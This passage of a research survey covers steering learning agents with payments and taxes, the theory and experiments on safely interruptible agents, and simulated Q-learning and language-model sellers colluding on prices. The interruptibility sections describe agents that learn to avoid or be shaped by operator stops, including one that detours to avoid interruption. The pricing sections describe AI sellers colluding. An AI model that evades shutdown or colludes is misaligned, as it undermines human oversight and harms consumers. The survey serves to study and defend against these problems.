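The tax result seems to contradict the finding that a fixed budget can't reliably steer learners, because it suggests that a temporary payment could also have a permanent effect. It can for some learners, such as the Q-learners in the first section. A brief payment of 3.1 moves them from all-B to all-A, where they stay once it ends, so the total cost is fixed however long the game continues.

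The two results make different assumptions about the learners. A specific learning rule, such as smooth Q-learning, determines where the population goes from each starting point. Its basins of attraction are fixed, so a planner can stop intervening once the population is in the right one. A no-regret guarantee limits only how much an agent misses out on in total. It allows long stretches of almost any behaviour and doesn't determine which equilibrium comes next. After a thousand rounds at all-A, two no-regret learners could both switch to B in the same round and never return.

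The learners in the impossibility proof are constructed to defeat the mediator, and they go back to the bad equilibrium whenever the payments allow it. Real agents are unlikely to behave this way. The proof shows that a planner who knows only that the agents have low regret can't rule out failure, not that temporary payments usually fail. A planner with good evidence of how the agents learn can calculate when to stop the payments. Otherwise, it is safer to keep the offer open, which may cost little.

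### Unknown learners and unknown games

Knowledge of the learning rule matters just as much to someone who can't offer payments. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (2026) points out that paying agents requires the authority to change the game, which an ordinary participant doesn't have. It studies when a participant can move learners to a target state by choosing its own actions.

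Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, prove that without knowing the learner's payoffs, a participant can't always reach the best outcome it could get by committing to a strategy and letting the learner respond. The proof uses two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever method the participant uses, some no-regret learner can play without revealing which game it is in, and in one of the games the participant falls short of that outcome by a fixed amount per round.

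The participant can succeed if it knows something about how the learner updates its behaviour. Suppose a learner with two actions always shifts toward the one with the higher current payoff. The participant can infer the learner's payoffs from these shifts and use them to choose its own strategy. The time it takes to infer the payoffs must be a vanishing share of the game's length.

A mediator that can pay agents may also have to learn about the game. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) studies mean-field games, which model very large populations where each agent responds to the population's overall behaviour. The mediator does not initially know the agents' payoffs or how their actions change their circumstances. It pays them to explore, uses what it observes to improve its estimates, and changes its target only occasionally so that the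 agents have time to respond.

This method requires agents to have low regret over every stretch of rounds, not just over the whole game. If that regret grows like √N, the average distance from the best outcome still falls roughly as fast as N^(−1/4), the same rate as for a mediator that knows a one-step game from the start. Even under this stronger assumption, it wouldn't be safe to stop the payments. Agents could return to a bad equilibrium and have no regret over any stretch they spend there, because each is giving the best reply to the others.

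### Targets that are not equilibria

A mediator can reduce its payments to zero only if the agents would have no reason to leave the target without the payments. In the altered game from the first section, B earns 1 more than A against an A-player, so the mediator must pay each agent at least 1 in every round for as long as it wants them all to stay at A.

When agents have payoffs of their own, Widmer and colleagues therefore compare the average payment with a benchmark instead of requiring it to vanish. The benchmark is the cost of topping up every action to the same maximum payoff, so that agents have no reason to prefer one action to another. Their method's average payment exceeds this benchmark by an amount that shrinks to zero. The benchmark may be higher than necessary, and they leave the search for lower ones to future work.

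In *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players*, Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (2025) find the same need for permanent payments in an investment game. Two players decide whether to invest without knowing whether conditions are good or bad. A mediator who knows the conditions can send them public signals and wants both to invest every time. If joint investment loses money on average, neither signals nor payments whose average per round shrinks to zero can keep them investing. If joint investment loses 2 in bad conditions, for instance, a payment slightly above 2 in every round would make investing the better choice in all conditions. A well-chosen signalling policy, announced before play begins, gives the players a better starting point and speeds up convergence, but the payments still have to continue.

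Incentives must also stay in place when the game has only one equilibrium and the planner wants to move it. In Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design*, a planner sets taxes and subsidies for agents whose costs it doesn't know. It alternates between testing incentives to learn those costs and setting better incentives based on its current estimates. The method assumes that each set of incentives produces exactly one equilibrium. For example, it can find the right toll for a road, but if the planner removed the toll, drivers would eventually return to their old routes.

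### Guiding a single agent

Paying or taxing every agent may be impractical in a large system. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, try to select an equilibrium by guiding only one agent. In one of their examples, it may be impossible to instruct every self-driving car at a busy junction but possible to tell one to yield, so that the others adjust.

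Their method adds a module to the chosen agent's decision process. The module receives a signal representing an extra goal and influences what the agent does, while the other agents learn to respond. The researchers first draw a diagram of whose best choice depends on whose. If two agents' choices depend on each other, learning separately may leave them with strategies that don't match. Guiding one agent can remove this circular dependence by giving the other something definite to respond to. The researchers report that the method worked in simulated movement tasks and in Hanabi, a cooperative card game.

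The method chooses among equilibria that are equally good for the agents' shared task, so the other agents lose nothing by following. Moving agents out of a worse equilibrium is harder. In a two-player A/B game, an outsider who makes one player choose A gives the other a reason to follow, since the other player then gets 4 from A and 2 from B. The outsider can leave once both players have learned that A has the higher payoff. If 100 agents who all choose B meet in random pairs, making one choose A raises A's average payoff for the others to only about 0.04, against almost 3 for B, so the other 99 have no reason to change.

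## What agents learn from safety stops in theory

Safety stops, unlike payments and taxes, usually aren't meant to change what agents learn. An operator who takes over a robot for a minute wants to prevent an accident, but the robot may learn from what happens in that minute and behave differently afterwards.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains on half of the robot's trips outside, and the operator then shuts it down and brings it back in. This reduces the average reward for a trip to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside and sort, even though carrying is more important.

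An agent is safely interruptible if stops during training do not change the policy it would follow without them. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, or state. The agent must learn to act as well as possible on the assumption that nobody will stop it again, however often operators have stopped it before.

In this approach, a stop replaces the agent's action with a preset one. The agent can then treat the result as evidence about the preset action rather than the one it would have chosen.

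### Why Q-learning ignores stops

When actions affect later rounds, the result in the Q-learning update is

result = reward + γ × (highest estimate in the next state)

The number γ, which is between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The formula uses the estimate for the best action in the next state, even if a stop may prevent the agent from taking it. A related method called Sarsa uses the estimate for the action the agent actually takes next. If a stop forces a bad action, this lowers Sarsa's estimate for the earlier action that led there.

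Orseau and Armstrong use a small example, with γ = 0.5, to prove that this difference matters. An agent can stay where it is and earn 0.9 every round, or earn 1 by moving to a second place, where it can keep earning 1 every round. Without stops, moving is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and staying is worth 1.8. If a stop forces the agent to take a zero-reward action on at least half of its visits to the second place, moving is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay, but Q-learning still values moving at 2.

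Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update uses the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends these results from occasional stops to any rule that changes an agent's actions. The corrected Sarsa ignores stops even though it learns only about its own policy, so the paper corrects the common explanation that Q-learning ignores stops because it can learn about one policy while following another. Methods that try out whole policies and keep the one with the most reward do adapt to stops, because stops change how much reward each policy gets.

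Q-learning's guarantee also requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which is impossible if an operator always stops it in the same place. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the agent disregard some stops, though fewer and fewer as training continues. In one version, on its nth visit to a state, the agent explores with probability 1/√n and disregards a stop with the same probability. Even if the operator presses the button on every visit, the agent still explores without being stopped with probability 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent keeps exploring indefinitely.

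On its hundredth visit, however, the agent still ignores one stop in ten, which few operators would accept in an emergency. Orseau and Armstrong do not settle whether the agent could become obedient faster without losing the guarantee.

### Learning from someone else's stops

These guarantees can fail when several agents learn together. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Both cars earn more for going fast and lose a little for driving too close to the car in front. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, while Bob, in the car behind, never intervenes. When Bob's car is very close, Adam doesn't brake, for fear of a collision.

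Bob's car learns that following closely keeps both cars moving fast, which outweighs the small penalty. One day there is snow on the road and Adam needs to slow down, but he is afraid to brake. Making Bob's car ignore its own stops would not have prevented this, because it never had any and learned from Adam's instead.

With several learners, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, and learning may never settle down. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore don't compare the agents' final policies with the best possible ones. They look at each step of learning instead, and call a system safely interruptible if it meets two conditions:

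- The agents can keep trying every action in every state, even as the probability that they obey a stop approaches 1.
- Given the agents' current estimates, the state and the action taken, the probability of each possible new estimate doesn't depend on how often stops take effect.

They prove three results for Q-learners that explore enough. First, agents that observe everyone's actions meet the definition, because they keep a separate estimate for each combination of actions, and a stop changes which combination occurs but not the reward for it. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 combinations to learn about in every state.

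Independent learners, which keep estimates only for their own actions, fail to keep safety stops from affecting what they learn. The reward for an agent's action depends on what the other agents do, which changes when someone stops them. The proof uses a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and get a reward of 1 if their choices match. If stops often force the second agent to play 1, the first agent's estimate for 0 falls.

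Independent learners do meet the definition if they receive a signal after each round showing whether anyone was stopped and discard the rounds in which someone was.

El Mhamdi and colleagues caution that stops change which states the agents visit and which actions they take, so some estimates receive more updates than others. If there are several equilibria, this can bias learning toward one of them, even in a system that meets the definition.

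The matching game shows how this can happen to agents that observe everyone's actions. Suppose both agents start with estimates of zero for all four combinations of actions, and stops force them to play 0 in the first few rounds. Their estimate for matching on 0 rises toward 1, while the one for matching on 1 stays at zero. If each agent then aims for the combination with the highest estimate, both keep playing 0 after the stops end. Each update was correct for the combination that occurred, but the stops determined which equilibrium the agents learned about first.

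### How stops move the boundary between basins

Independent learners can be affected even if they already have plenty of experience of both actions. Suppose a large population plays the matching game in random pairs, and stops force each agent to play 0 in 30% of rounds, whatever it would have chosen. If a share q of the agents' free choices are 0, a partner plays 0 with probability

0.3 + 0.7q

Playing 0 is better when this exceeds one half, which happens when q is above 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. Without stops, q would have to exceed 50%.

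For example, if 40% of free choices are 0, the population would move to all-1 without stops. With stops, partners play 0 in 58% of rounds, so agents increasingly choose 0 for themselves. Once more than half of their free choices are 0, the operators can end the stops and the population will still move to all-0. If the stops end earlier, the population moves back toward all-1.

A population that has already settled on action 1 stays there, because its members still meet a partner playing 1 in 70% of rounds. If stops affect more than half of all rounds, action 0 is better whatever agents choose when they aren't stopped, so everyone choosing 1 is no longer an equilibrium.

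Neither equilibrium is better in the matching game, but in the A/B game of the first section, switching equilibria can leave the agents worse off. Suppose stops force agents to play the safe action B in 30% of rounds. For A to remain the better action, it must make up about 86% of free choices instead of 60%. A population that freely chooses A 80% of the time plays it in only 56% of rounds, so it shifts toward B. If A has fallen below 60% of free choices by the time the stops end, the population ends up at the worse equilibrium. Safety stops usually impose a cautious action, so they probably move agents toward the cautious equilibrium more often than away from it.

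### What discarding stopped rounds restores

If the agents in the matching game discard every round in which their partner was stopped, they learn only from the partner's free choices. The threshold returns to 50%, so the population that starts with 40% of its free choices on 0 moves to all-1, as it would have without stops.

This works because the stops are unrelated to what the partner was about to do. In El Mhamdi and colleagues' model, the decision to stop an agent comes before the agent chooses its action. Many safety systems check the action an agent is about to take. Suppose such a system blocks 30% of attempts to play 1 and substitutes 0. Partners still play 0 with probability 0.3 + 0.7q, so the threshold is again 29% for agents that learn from every round. But the partner had chosen 1 in every discarded round, so the remaining rounds contain too many 0s, and discarding raises the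 threshold only to 41%.

The table gives the share of free choices that must be 0 for 0 to look like the better action.

| Stop rate | Learn from every round | Discard, stops at random | Discard, stops only on attempts to play 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 44% | 50% | 47% |
| 30% | 29% | 50% | 41% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 33% |

(In the last column, the stop rate is the share of attempts to play 1 that the system blocks.)

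Orseau and Armstrong, and El Mhamdi and colleagues, both warn that deleting experiences can bias learning. The bias can be severe if the outcome of an action triggers the stop. For instance, an action that earns 2 nine times out of ten and loses 20 otherwise has an average payoff of −0.2. If every loss triggers a stop and the agent discards those rounds, the agent learns that the action earns 2.

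Discarding stopped rounds also can't undo a stop's effect on where the agents are. For example, two robots might earn 1 in each round they work at the same site, north or south, while every stop sends both to the north site. They discard the stopped round but learn from the next one, which begins in the north. They may learn that staying there earns 1 long before they know much about the south, and then remain there after the stops end. This is El Mhamdi and colleagues' caveat again, and their theorem about discarding doesn't remove it.

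If every agent discards a round whenever any agent is stopped, large systems may have little experience left to learn from. If operators independently stop each agent in 5% of rounds, ten agents keep about 60% of their rounds, but 100 agents keep only 0.6%. Agents that interact only in pairs could probably keep far more by discarding just the rounds in which they or their partner were stopped.

Even when discarding works perfectly, it prepares agents for a world without stops, which hurts them if the stops continue. In the matching game with 30% random stops, agents that discard may settle at all-1. They earn 0.7 on average when they choose freely, because their partner is forced to play 0 in 30% of those rounds. At all-0 they would earn 1 every time.

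Discarding would also block some useful interventions. In the first section, an outsider forced 61 of 100 agents to play A until the other 39 discovered that A had the higher payoff. If the 39 had discarded every round that involved a forced agent, they would still have found B better, and the intervention would have had no lasting effect.

### Neural-network learners

All of these proofs concern agents that keep a separate estimate for each state and action. Modern systems mostly use neural networks, in which learning about one state can change behaviour in others. El Mhamdi and colleagues left neural networks to future work, noting that a network might adapt too closely to the states that stops push it into. They suggested training more often on experiences from long stretches without stops. Little research since has tested stops on several neural-network learners at once.

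An early experiment with single agents fits the theory. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) trained two programs to cross a small grid on which they might be stopped. Rainbow, a neural-network form of Q-learning, took the same route it would have taken without stops. A2C, which learns from the results of its current policy, took a detour to avoid being stopped. Rainbow's result depended on crediting each reward to the action it carried out rather than the one it proposed.

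In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) trained a network with a memory to fly a simulated drone among ten other aircraft. During training, the part of the network that chooses actions did not learn directly from overridden steps, much as in the discarding rule. Yet overrides affected the trained drone after it regained control. In 15% of paired runs, it later crashed in the run with an override but not in the matching run without one.

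The override changed the network's memory as well as the drone's position. When the researchers copied that memory into a drone that had flown without an override, crashes became more common. Erasing the memory when the drone regained control made matters worse, because it also removed useful information. Networks designed to keep track of overrides reduced the 15% to between 4% and 6%. The effects of a stop can therefore outlast it, even when the agent learns nothing from it. The other aircraft in the simulation did not learn, so the experiment could not show whether overrides affect equilibrium selection.

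The closest evidence from several neural-network agents learning together concerns standing restrictions rather than stops. Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a "shield" that makes prohibited actions less likely or rules them out. In a two-player Stag Hunt, unshielded agents learned to hunt hare and earned about 2 per round. When the shield ruled out hare, agents could only hunt stag, and they earned 5.

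The experiments with partly shielded groups are more informative. In a version of the Stag Hunt where five agents move around a grid, the group caught more stags when more of the agents were shielded. The effect was strongest when all five shared one network, so that training the shielded agents also changed the unshielded ones. But the shields stayed on throughout, and the agents might have gone back to safer food if the shields had been removed.

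*Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2025) also uses the term "safely interruptible", but for language models that can accept a partner's good suggestions and resist misleading ones. None of these studies applies safety stops to a group of neural-network learners for a while and then checks which equilibrium the group reaches after the stops end.

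## Simulations of Q-learning sellers under intervention

Researchers have disturbed groups of learning agents much more often in simulated markets, where Q-learning programs set prices for competing sellers. Most of these studies use a market that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues introduced in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020).

### Two sellers and fifteen prices

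Each of two sellers offers a product that costs 1 to make. In every period, both choose a price at the same time from a list of 15 between 1.43 and 1.97. If they charge p₁ and p₂, the first seller sells

q₁ = exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

units and earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁. The 1 at the end of the denominator stands for customers who buy from neither seller.

If the sellers met only once, the only equilibrium would be for both to charge about 1.473, the competitive price, and earn 0.22 each. Together they would earn most by both charging the monopoly price of about 1.925, which gives each 0.34. But a seller whose rival charges 1.925 can earn 0.41 by cutting its price to about 1.66, which leaves the rival with 0.20. When the market continues indefinitely, high prices can also be an equilibrium, as long as retaliation would make any price cut unprofitable.

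Each program remembers only the two prices from the previous period. It therefore distinguishes 15 × 15 = 225 states and keeps 3,375 value estimates, one for each price in each state. At first it picks prices at random, but it does so less and less often. After a million periods, only about 2% of its choices are random.

Calvano and colleagues ended a run when neither program's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods. Across 1,000 runs, the sellers' final profits were 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, although the programs had not been told to collude and could not communicate. With four sellers, the figure was 56%.

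### A forced price cut

Once the programs had finished learning, the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for one period, to the level that would earn it the most in that period. The rival cut its own price in the next period, and both then returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival cut its price to about 1.54. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lowered the total profit of the seller that made it.

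Calvano and colleagues interpret the rival's response as punishment, which each seller avoids by keeping its price high. Two other results fit this interpretation. Programs that give little weight to future profits, and so have little to lose from retaliation, settle near competitive prices. After a small forced cut, both sellers cut their prices further in the next period, which Calvano and colleagues argue would be hard to explain if prices were only drifting back to a stable level.

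How to lower prices depends on whether this interpretation is right. If retaliation makes every deviation unprofitable, high prices are an equilibrium, and an intervention has to move the sellers to a different one. If some deviation would be profitable but the sellers have never tried it, high prices are only a rest point of learning, and more experience could lower them.

### An audit of 1,024 pairs

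Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market for 2 million periods each. They then froze the sellers' strategies, stopping all learning and exploration. Prices averaged 0.67 on a collusion index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

The response to a forced price cut was the same as in 2020. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and in 1,006 pairs both sellers returned to their old pattern, after 4.7 periods on average. But the rival also cut its price in 960 pairs when a seller was forced to raise its price to the monopoly level, so the response is not specific to being undercut. In those pairs the rival cut its price to about 1.51 on average, and prices then recovered.

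There are only 225 states, so Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could follow the path from every one. In 914 pairs (89%), all the states lead to the same prices or the same repeating cycle of prices. These pairs have a single basin of attraction, so prices must return after any disturbance. Pairs with randomly filled tables also returned in 70% of trials, but they took 14 periods on average instead of 5.

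The sellers also played against a scripted opponent that charges a high price until a seller undercuts it and the competitive price forever after. Within four periods, 77% of the sellers had undercut it and permanently lost its cooperation. The sellers had enough memory to do better, since punishment strategies written by hand fit in a table the same size as theirs.

A one-period price cut loses money in 92% of pairs, because it gains 0.035 at once and loses 0.208 later. However, a seller that deviates doesn't have to return to its old strategy after one period. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated each seller's best possible plan against a partner whose strategy was frozen, and found that it raised the seller's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already following such a plan. Both sellers were doing so in only one pair, so the other 1,023 pairs were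 not at an equilibrium.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that high prices persist because the sellers never try the deviations that would be profitable. As exploration fades, a pair of sellers visits fewer states, and its estimates for the rest stay inaccurate. A longer price list spreads the same amount of exploration over more states, so it should make coordination harder. In their simulations, the index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.23 with 200.

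### How each side answers the other

In their own 2020 check, Calvano and colleagues found that in about half of their runs, each seller's strategy was a best response to the other's along the path they actually followed. The average loss from imperfect play was 0.2% on that path and 1.8% across all 225 states. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe this check covered only single changes of price, after which the seller resumes its old strategy. If so, the two findings are compatible. The programs give each period's profit 95% of the weight of the one before, so a gain repeated in every period is worth 20 times as much as a single gain. Small improvements in many states could therefore add up to 17.5%.

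The audited sellers might not have finished learning, because their training stopped after a fixed time, so the researchers trained five more pairs under the 2020 stopping rule. The best plan still gained 10.4%, though five pairs are too few to estimate the gain precisely.

The further price drop after a small cut is weaker evidence of punishment than it seems. Sellers learn about unusual states mostly while their rivals are still choosing prices at random, and the best price against a random rival in this market is about 1.57. A seller in an unusual state may therefore charge a low price without having learned to retaliate.

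Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, responding to other critics in *Algorithmic Collusion*, maintain that programs that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. Some Q-learners clearly learn to punish. The one in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) settled on cooperating with a cooperative rival and punishing a deviation for one period.

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) found punishment among newer programs that use neural networks and can choose any price within a range. After about 50,000 periods, far fewer than Q-learning needs, a one-period price cut was unprofitable in 36% of tests. But the figure was 41% after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive. Finding that a price cut is unprofitable therefore doesn't show that punishment keeps prices high. The test also leaves out longer deviations, which were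 the profitable ones in the audit.

On the evidence so far, retaliation discourages the simplest price cut, but most pairs of sellers in the standard market are not at an equilibrium. The audit covers one market and one type of program, so more advanced sellers could behave differently.

### Shocks and new partners

Frozen sellers respond only to the previous period's prices, so however long an outsider controls their prices, only the last pair of prices affects what they do afterwards. For nine out of ten pairs of sellers, every pair of prices leads back to the old pattern, typically within about five periods, so a temporary price cap would have no lasting effect. For the rest, a shock could move prices to a different pattern, but this would be rare, because the largest basin covers 99.3% of possible price pairs on average across all pairs of sellers.

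A price cap could have a lasting effect on sellers that are still learning if it stayed in force long enough to change their value estimates. A seller is unlikely to learn from a single forced cut that deviating is profitable, because one-period cuts usually lose money. It would have to discover a profitable sequence of prices while its rival's behavior was also changing.

Giving sellers new partners has a much larger effect. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired frozen sellers from different training runs, the collusion index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. It fell to 0.14 even when the sellers had previously been charging the same price. Each seller's strategy had brought prices back up only when paired with its old partner's strategy.

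Sellers that keep learning after re-matching partly rebuild their high prices. In a re-matching test from the 2020 study, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also describe, profits fell from 85% to about 20% of the way to the monopoly level, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. If sellers change prices once an hour, 10,000 periods take more than a year. Re-matching could therefore lower prices for a long time, even though its effect is temporary.

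A regulator can't usually assign sellers new rivals, but new competitors or compulsory retraining might disrupt coordination in a similar way. Calvano and colleagues simulated a seller that enters and leaves the market at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 periods on average. Profits had been 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, and they fell to less than 60%. This reduced collusion more than any other change they tried, but prices stayed well above competitive levels. The seller came and went throughout the programs' training, so the test does not show how a sudden new competitor would affect programs trained without one.

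### Intervening while the programs learn

The economists Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued in 2023 that seemingly collusive prices result from too little exploration, and that a regulator could avoid them by intervening during learning. The timing matters because the programs explore less over time. In the 2020 market, each program still makes about two thirds of its choices at random after 100,000 periods, but only about 3 in 10,000 after 2 million. A late subsidy for low prices would have little effect, because programs that almost never try a low price would almost never receive it.

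The end of exploration also makes it hard to judge whether an early intervention has worked. Programs that stop exploring while the intervention is in force may keep their low prices after it ends only because they no longer test alternatives.

### Platform rules that favour cheaper sellers

An online marketplace can influence prices by choosing which products to show customers. Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest studied two rules for making this choice in 2023. Under the simpler one, a seller's current price determines whether customers see its product. The other also takes past prices into account.

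Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, tested whether the effects of these rules last after the rules are removed. They trained Q-learning sellers under each rule for 3 million periods, with 20 runs per rule, then tested the learned strategies in the ordinary two-seller market. The table shows the results. The profit index runs from 0 at the competitive profit to 1 at the monopoly profit. The price index, calculated here from the average prices, is the collusion index used above.

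| Rule during training | Average prices without the rule | Profit index | Price index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.81 and 1.82 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Current price decides | 1.45 and 1.72 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Past prices also count | 1.52 and 1.57 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

Most of the effect therefore remained after the rules ended, but the simpler rule's result looks better when measured by profit than by price. One seller charged slightly less than the competitive price, while the other charged much more and sold little.

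These prices are also not an equilibrium. A seller charging 1.72 against a rival at 1.45 earns about 0.17 but could earn 0.21 by cutting its price to about 1.46. The test shows that the learned strategies outlast the rule, but this seller would probably change its price if it started exploring again.

In 2022, Gianluca Brero and co-authors instead had a learning program choose the platform's rules, taking into account how sellers learn to respond. Sivachandran and Paleja did not include these learned rules in their withdrawal test.

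### Randomised update times

In the 2020 market, both sellers always change their prices at the same moment. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) instead lets each seller update at random times. When one seller updates, the other updates at the same moment with probability q, so they always update together at q = 1 and independently at q = 0.

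The effect depends on what the sellers can observe:

- Sellers with no memory of prices reach high prices when they update together, but price at roughly the competitive level when they update independently.
- Sellers that see only their rival's average price since their own last update need a high q to collude. At low q, their profits are barely above those of sellers that price at random.
- Sellers that see their rival's current price keep profits very high even when they update independently.

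The researchers explain the result for sellers without memory using a version with just two prices, high and low. When both sellers charge the low price, their estimates of its value fall together until the high price looks better to both. They then switch at the same time, and both find the high price profitable. If only one seller updates its estimates, it raises its price alone, loses customers and goes back to the low price.

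Conjeaud and colleagues also switched sellers from simultaneous to independent updates partway through a run, after 100,000 updates during which the sellers repeatedly returned to high prices. The sellers then charged low prices most of the time. This shows that the measure can break up existing collusion, but the researchers did not switch back to simultaneous updates. Because these sellers keep exploring at a constant rate, high prices would probably return if simultaneous updates did. In that case, randomised timing would have to stay in place.

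Random timing alone has little effect on sellers that can see current prices. Conjeaud and colleagues suggest that platforms should give pricing programs only averages over time. This is difficult where customers can see current prices, because a seller's program can collect them too.

### Penalising retaliation

Sivachandran and Paleja's own method changes how the sellers' programs learn. It compares the prices a seller charges after its rival has set a low price with those it charges after a high one. The difference between the two patterns is a number D, which is 0 if the seller behaves the same way in both cases and 1 if the patterns have no price in common. The program then learns from

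profit − λ × D

instead of from profit alone. Profit is measured as a share of the monopoly profit, so at λ = 0.2 a seller whose two patterns have no price in common loses a fifth of the monopoly profit in every period.

Sivachandran and Paleja prove that, with two sellers, a large enough penalty rules out any resting point at which the threat of punishment sustains an equilibrium. But both sellers could still charge the monopoly price regardless of what the other does, which involves no retaliation and incurs no penalty. The method therefore also gives the programs invented experiences, five for each seller every 100 periods, in which a seller undercuts its rival and the rival does not respond.

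With both the penalty and the invented experiences in place and λ at 0.2 or more, the average profit index fell from 0.88 to below 0.01. At λ = 0.05, the combination had little effect. The penalty alone reduced collusion only partly, and the invented experiences alone hardly changed it.

When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, a rival trained with the penalty did not respond, yet some collusion remained. Retaliation therefore can't be the only thing that keeps prices high. But telling sellers that undercutting pays did not eliminate collusion either while their rivals could still respond to a cut. High prices seem to result partly from retaliation and partly from sellers not learning that undercutting pays.

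The method also worked with three sellers, with neural-network programs, and in a market where firms choose quantities instead of prices. In all of these experiments, Sivachandran and Paleja kept the penalty on throughout training, so they did not test whether the effect lasts after the penalty is removed. It could last, because the competitive price is an equilibrium without the penalty, but sellers that explored widely again might return to high prices. The method requires every seller to run the modified program, although sellers as a group earn less when they do.

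### Who chooses the settings

Collusion in these simulations also depends on chosen settings, such as the learning rate and the amount of exploration. Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, treat this choice as a game between the programs' designers. They simulated a million combinations of settings in a simpler market with seven prices, running each combination 40 times for 40,000 rounds.

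If each designer chooses the settings that earn the most given the other's choice, the only equilibrium has prices only slightly above competitive levels. The highly collusive results require designers to choose settings jointly. A regulator could therefore check whether competing sellers get their programs and settings from the same supplier. But the designers in this model also count profits earned during learning, which makes long exploration expensive. A firm that trains its program in a simulator before using it doesn't face that cost.

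### Auditing sellers from their prices

A regulator can check how sellers behave instead of changing how they learn, for example by testing pricing programs before firms use them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso propose that firms run the tests from the paper's audit on any pricing program, including a test that matches it with unfamiliar partners. If high prices disappear with a new partner, the program has not learned a collusive strategy that works with every rival, but it could still produce high prices with the rivals it trained with.

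Another way is to use market data. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes an audit based on swap regret, the extra profit a seller would have earned by consistently replacing one of its prices with another. For example, the auditor asks how much more the seller would have earned by charging 1.60 every time it charged 1.78, with its rival's prices unchanged. Under this approach, a seller is competitive if its swap regret shrinks toward zero over time.

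In the 2020 market, a seller that always charges 1.78 against a rival doing the same earns 0.32 per period. It would have earned 0.36 at 1.60, so its swap regret is about 10% of its profit. The auditor doesn't need to see the program's code or know whether the seller keeps its price high to avoid retaliation or because it has never tried a lower one. Any seller can pass the audit by using a standard learning method with low swap regret, whatever its rivals do.

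The audit needs data on what happens at prices the seller rarely charges. In the basic version, the number of periods required grows with the inverse square of the probability that the seller tries each price. A seller that explores in 2% of periods needs 100 times as much data as one that explores in 20%. Programs that have stopped exploring provide almost no such data. Hartline notes, however, that later work relaxes the requirement for a minimum exploration rate.

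Some lawmakers have instead tried to prevent pricing programs from communicating implicitly. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that such rules can conflict with competitive learning. They prove that in some games, a broad class of learning programs with low swap regret inevitably produces patterns of play that contain useful information about what others will do. A strict ban on such information would therefore rule out programs that pass the audit. However, the proof relies on specially constructed games, and Hartline and colleagues note that some learning methods provably reach the competitive equilibrium in certain models of price competition.

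An audit based on prices can also miss collusion if the auditor doesn't know the sellers' costs, because the auditor then has to assume whichever costs make the sellers' behaviour look most competitive. In the 2020 market, two sellers with a cost of 1 who both charge 1.78 look exactly like competitive sellers with a cost of about 1.35. Hartline reports that some Q-learning sellers in simulations passed the audit because their high prices would have been competitive at higher costs.

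## Experiments with language models as sellers under regulation

A language model can set prices without any training in the market where it sells. Its parameters stay fixed and it keeps nothing from one request to the next, so it can adapt only through the text it receives. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) uses such models as sellers in the two-seller market of the previous section. Each period, a model receives its goal, its unit cost, a ceiling on what customers would pay, and both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past periods. It also receives two files of notes that it wrote the period before, one for plans and one for insights. It then rewrites the notes and chooses a price.

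In a test with a single seller, GPT-4 settled at the most profitable price in all 12 runs when it kept its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased them after every period. The notes take the place of a Q-learner's value estimates, and they are text that a researcher can read, edit or delete.

### Two wordings of the same goal

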